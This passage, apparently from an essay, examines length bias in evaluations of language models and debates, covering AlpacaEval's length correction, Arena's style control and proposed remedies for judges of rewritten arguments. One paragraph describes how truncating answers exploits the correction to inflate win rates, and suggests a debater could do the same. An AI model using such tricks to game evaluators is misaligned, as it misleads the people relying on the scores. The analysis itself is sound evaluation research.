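The correction made the benchmark much harder to influence through length. GPT-4's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. After correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed Arena) also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement was suggestive but not statistically significant (p = .07). Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias.

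Hu and colleagues criticise the method because its win rates differ from human votes by up to 24 points. Most of that comparison is unfair, because the correction estimates win rates at equal length and those people judged answers of unequal length. The corrected figures are closer to the votes on matched answers in eight of the table's nine rows. The more serious problem is that the correction gave the concise answers from Llama and Qwen win rates of 26% and 31%, while people comparing them with matched references gave them 7% and 9%. Some of the losses that the correction attributed to brevity seem to have had other causes.

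*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also argues that the regression can separate a model's quality from the length of its answers only if that length varies, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. A debate organiser could easily face the same problem. If the rewriter always lengthens the arguments for one kind of answer, no analysis of the verdicts can show whether judges prefer those arguments for their content or their length.

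The correction can also create a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A debater who knew about such a correction might likewise keep weak arguments short to benefit from it.

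### Style control on human votes

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to people's votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added terms for the answers' length, headers, bold text and lists to the model that turns votes into a ranking. The length gap is measured relative to the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

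In Scale AI's votes, when one answer was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other, the longer answer won 67% of the time, the shorter one won 20%, and the rest were ties. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th in the ranking.

Differences of 2,000 tokens are far larger than those in a debate, but the length effect may be stronger between short texts. Zilinskas and colleagues split the French answers at the median length. A one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones. The small average effect could therefore understate how much length matters in arguments of a few hundred words.

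These corrections have grown more complicated. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search ranking to uncorrected votes in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms to some rankings for two more biases, including a preference for the answer on the left. A newer ranking of AI agents also uses behaviour such as retries and file downloads, so it depends less on votes. Each change dealt with an influence that the earlier formula had missed, so a correction for debates would probably need similar updates.

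The choice of correction can determine which model ranks first. On the French government's leaderboard, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side.

Suppose 60% of judges in a debate choose an argument that is 1.5 times as long as the opposing argument. To estimate the result at equal length, an organiser would subtract k × ln(1.5) from the log-odds. With a k of 0.6, the estimate is 54%, so the longer argument still wins. It loses with a k of 1.1, which gives 49%, or a k of 2, which gives 40%. All three values of k are consistent with the evidence so far. When the corrected and uncorrected verdicts disagree, it would be safer to call the debate undecided and rerun it with arguments closer in length than to trust either verdict.

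### When the better side needs more words

The main objection to both matching and correction is that they can remove real merit. In the landscape dispute, the original case for 1850 was 3.3 times as long as its opponent because it had more evidence. If 80% of judges chose it, a correction with a k of 0.6 would lower its share to 66%, and a k of 2 would lower it to 26%, overturning a sensible verdict. The higher value comes from the detective-story debates, where the longer side also had a second reason, so using it as a correction would treat that reason as padding.

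Length matching causes similar damage when it forces a rewriter to cut. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what chatbots leave out after learning that a user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical answer shrank from 530 words to 152, and the share fell from 96% to 89%. Both models dropped optional points more readily than critical ones. These were very deep cuts to answers, so the results may not apply directly to moderate cuts to arguments, though even one missing reason can decide a close debate.

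People's preference for longer text is still a poor guide to merit in some fields. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the medical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer, but often no better on the qualities that matter most for safety. An organiser can't assume that the longer argument deserves its advantage.

The best reply to the objection is to treat the debater's words and the rewriter's words differently. A debater may write more because there is more to say, while padding from a rewriter carries no merit at all. An organiser who keeps the original texts could therefore correct only for the change in the length ratio:

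correction = k × [ln(ratio after rewriting) − ln(ratio before rewriting)].

If the case for 1850 is 3.3 times as long as the opposing case both before and after the rewrite, the correction is zero. If two 200-word arguments become 230 and 150 words and k is 0.6, the organiser subtracts about 0.26 from the log-odds for the longer one, a change of about 6 percentage points in an even debate. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of correction.

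The length correction would still fail when the rewriter changes the content. A 6-point adjustment compensates for the judge's response to length if the shorter argument lost 50 words of repetition, but it is far too small if the argument lost its best reason. The organiser would also need to decide whether the added words are padding. Borisov and colleagues measure unnecessary text as the number of characters beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. For an argument, the comparison would be with the shortest version that keeps every reason. But they worked with questions such as what the capital of a country is, and they revised or removed items when reviewers disagreed about what was sufficient. Reviewers would presumably disagree much more about arguments.

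### Warnings, originals and parallel lists

Organisers could also change what judges see or what they know about the rewriting. Researchers have not tested any of these remedies on people judging rewritten debates.

| Remedy | What it might help with | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn judges about length | Bulk and false impressions of care | Untested | Detective-story judges who noticed a biased style sided with it less often |
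| Show the originals beside the rewrites | Reasons that the rewriter dropped or added | Untested | No close comparison |
| List each side's reasons in parallel | Bulk and differences in presentation | Untested | Lawyers' scoring of legal work against fixed criteria |

A general instruction to ignore length is easy to add but may not work. The detective-story experiment is only weak evidence that noticing a bias protects judges. Many people also want detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was among the features that carried the most weight in people's ratings of AI responses, and 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed responses at least once, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. Some judges would have to give up a preference they hold deliberately, and others might overreact and penalise an argument that needed its length. Telling judges what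 happened in the debate they are reading would be more useful, for example that the rewriter expanded one argument from 150 words to 190 without adding a reason.

Showing judges the original arguments would let them find reasons that the rewriter dropped or invented, which word counts can't reveal. But it doubles the reading and brings back the differences in style that the rewriter removed. A tired judge might read only one version. Asking each debater to check the rewrite of its own argument might catch the same errors without adding to the judge's work, although a debater would have little reason to report changes that helped it.

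Parallel lists put each reason next to the other side's reply, so a judge can see when a long passage contains only one point. They also make the number of reasons more obvious, which could encourage judges to count arguments instead of weighing them, as the less involved students in Petty and Cacioppo's study did. A debater could exploit this by splitting one reason into three.

The lawyers' results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on structure. When they scored outputs one at a time against criteria that experts had written, the higher-quality output came out ahead only 54% of the time, compared with 67% in direct comparisons. Scoring also took a median of 4.7 minutes, against 1.9 for direct comparison. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Some of the advantage of direct comparison probably came from the lawyers' preference for length, so the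 gap may exaggerate how much the criteria reduced accuracy. A parallel list would still let judges compare the two sides as a whole. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which the criteria guide a direct comparison rather than produce a score, but they did not test it.
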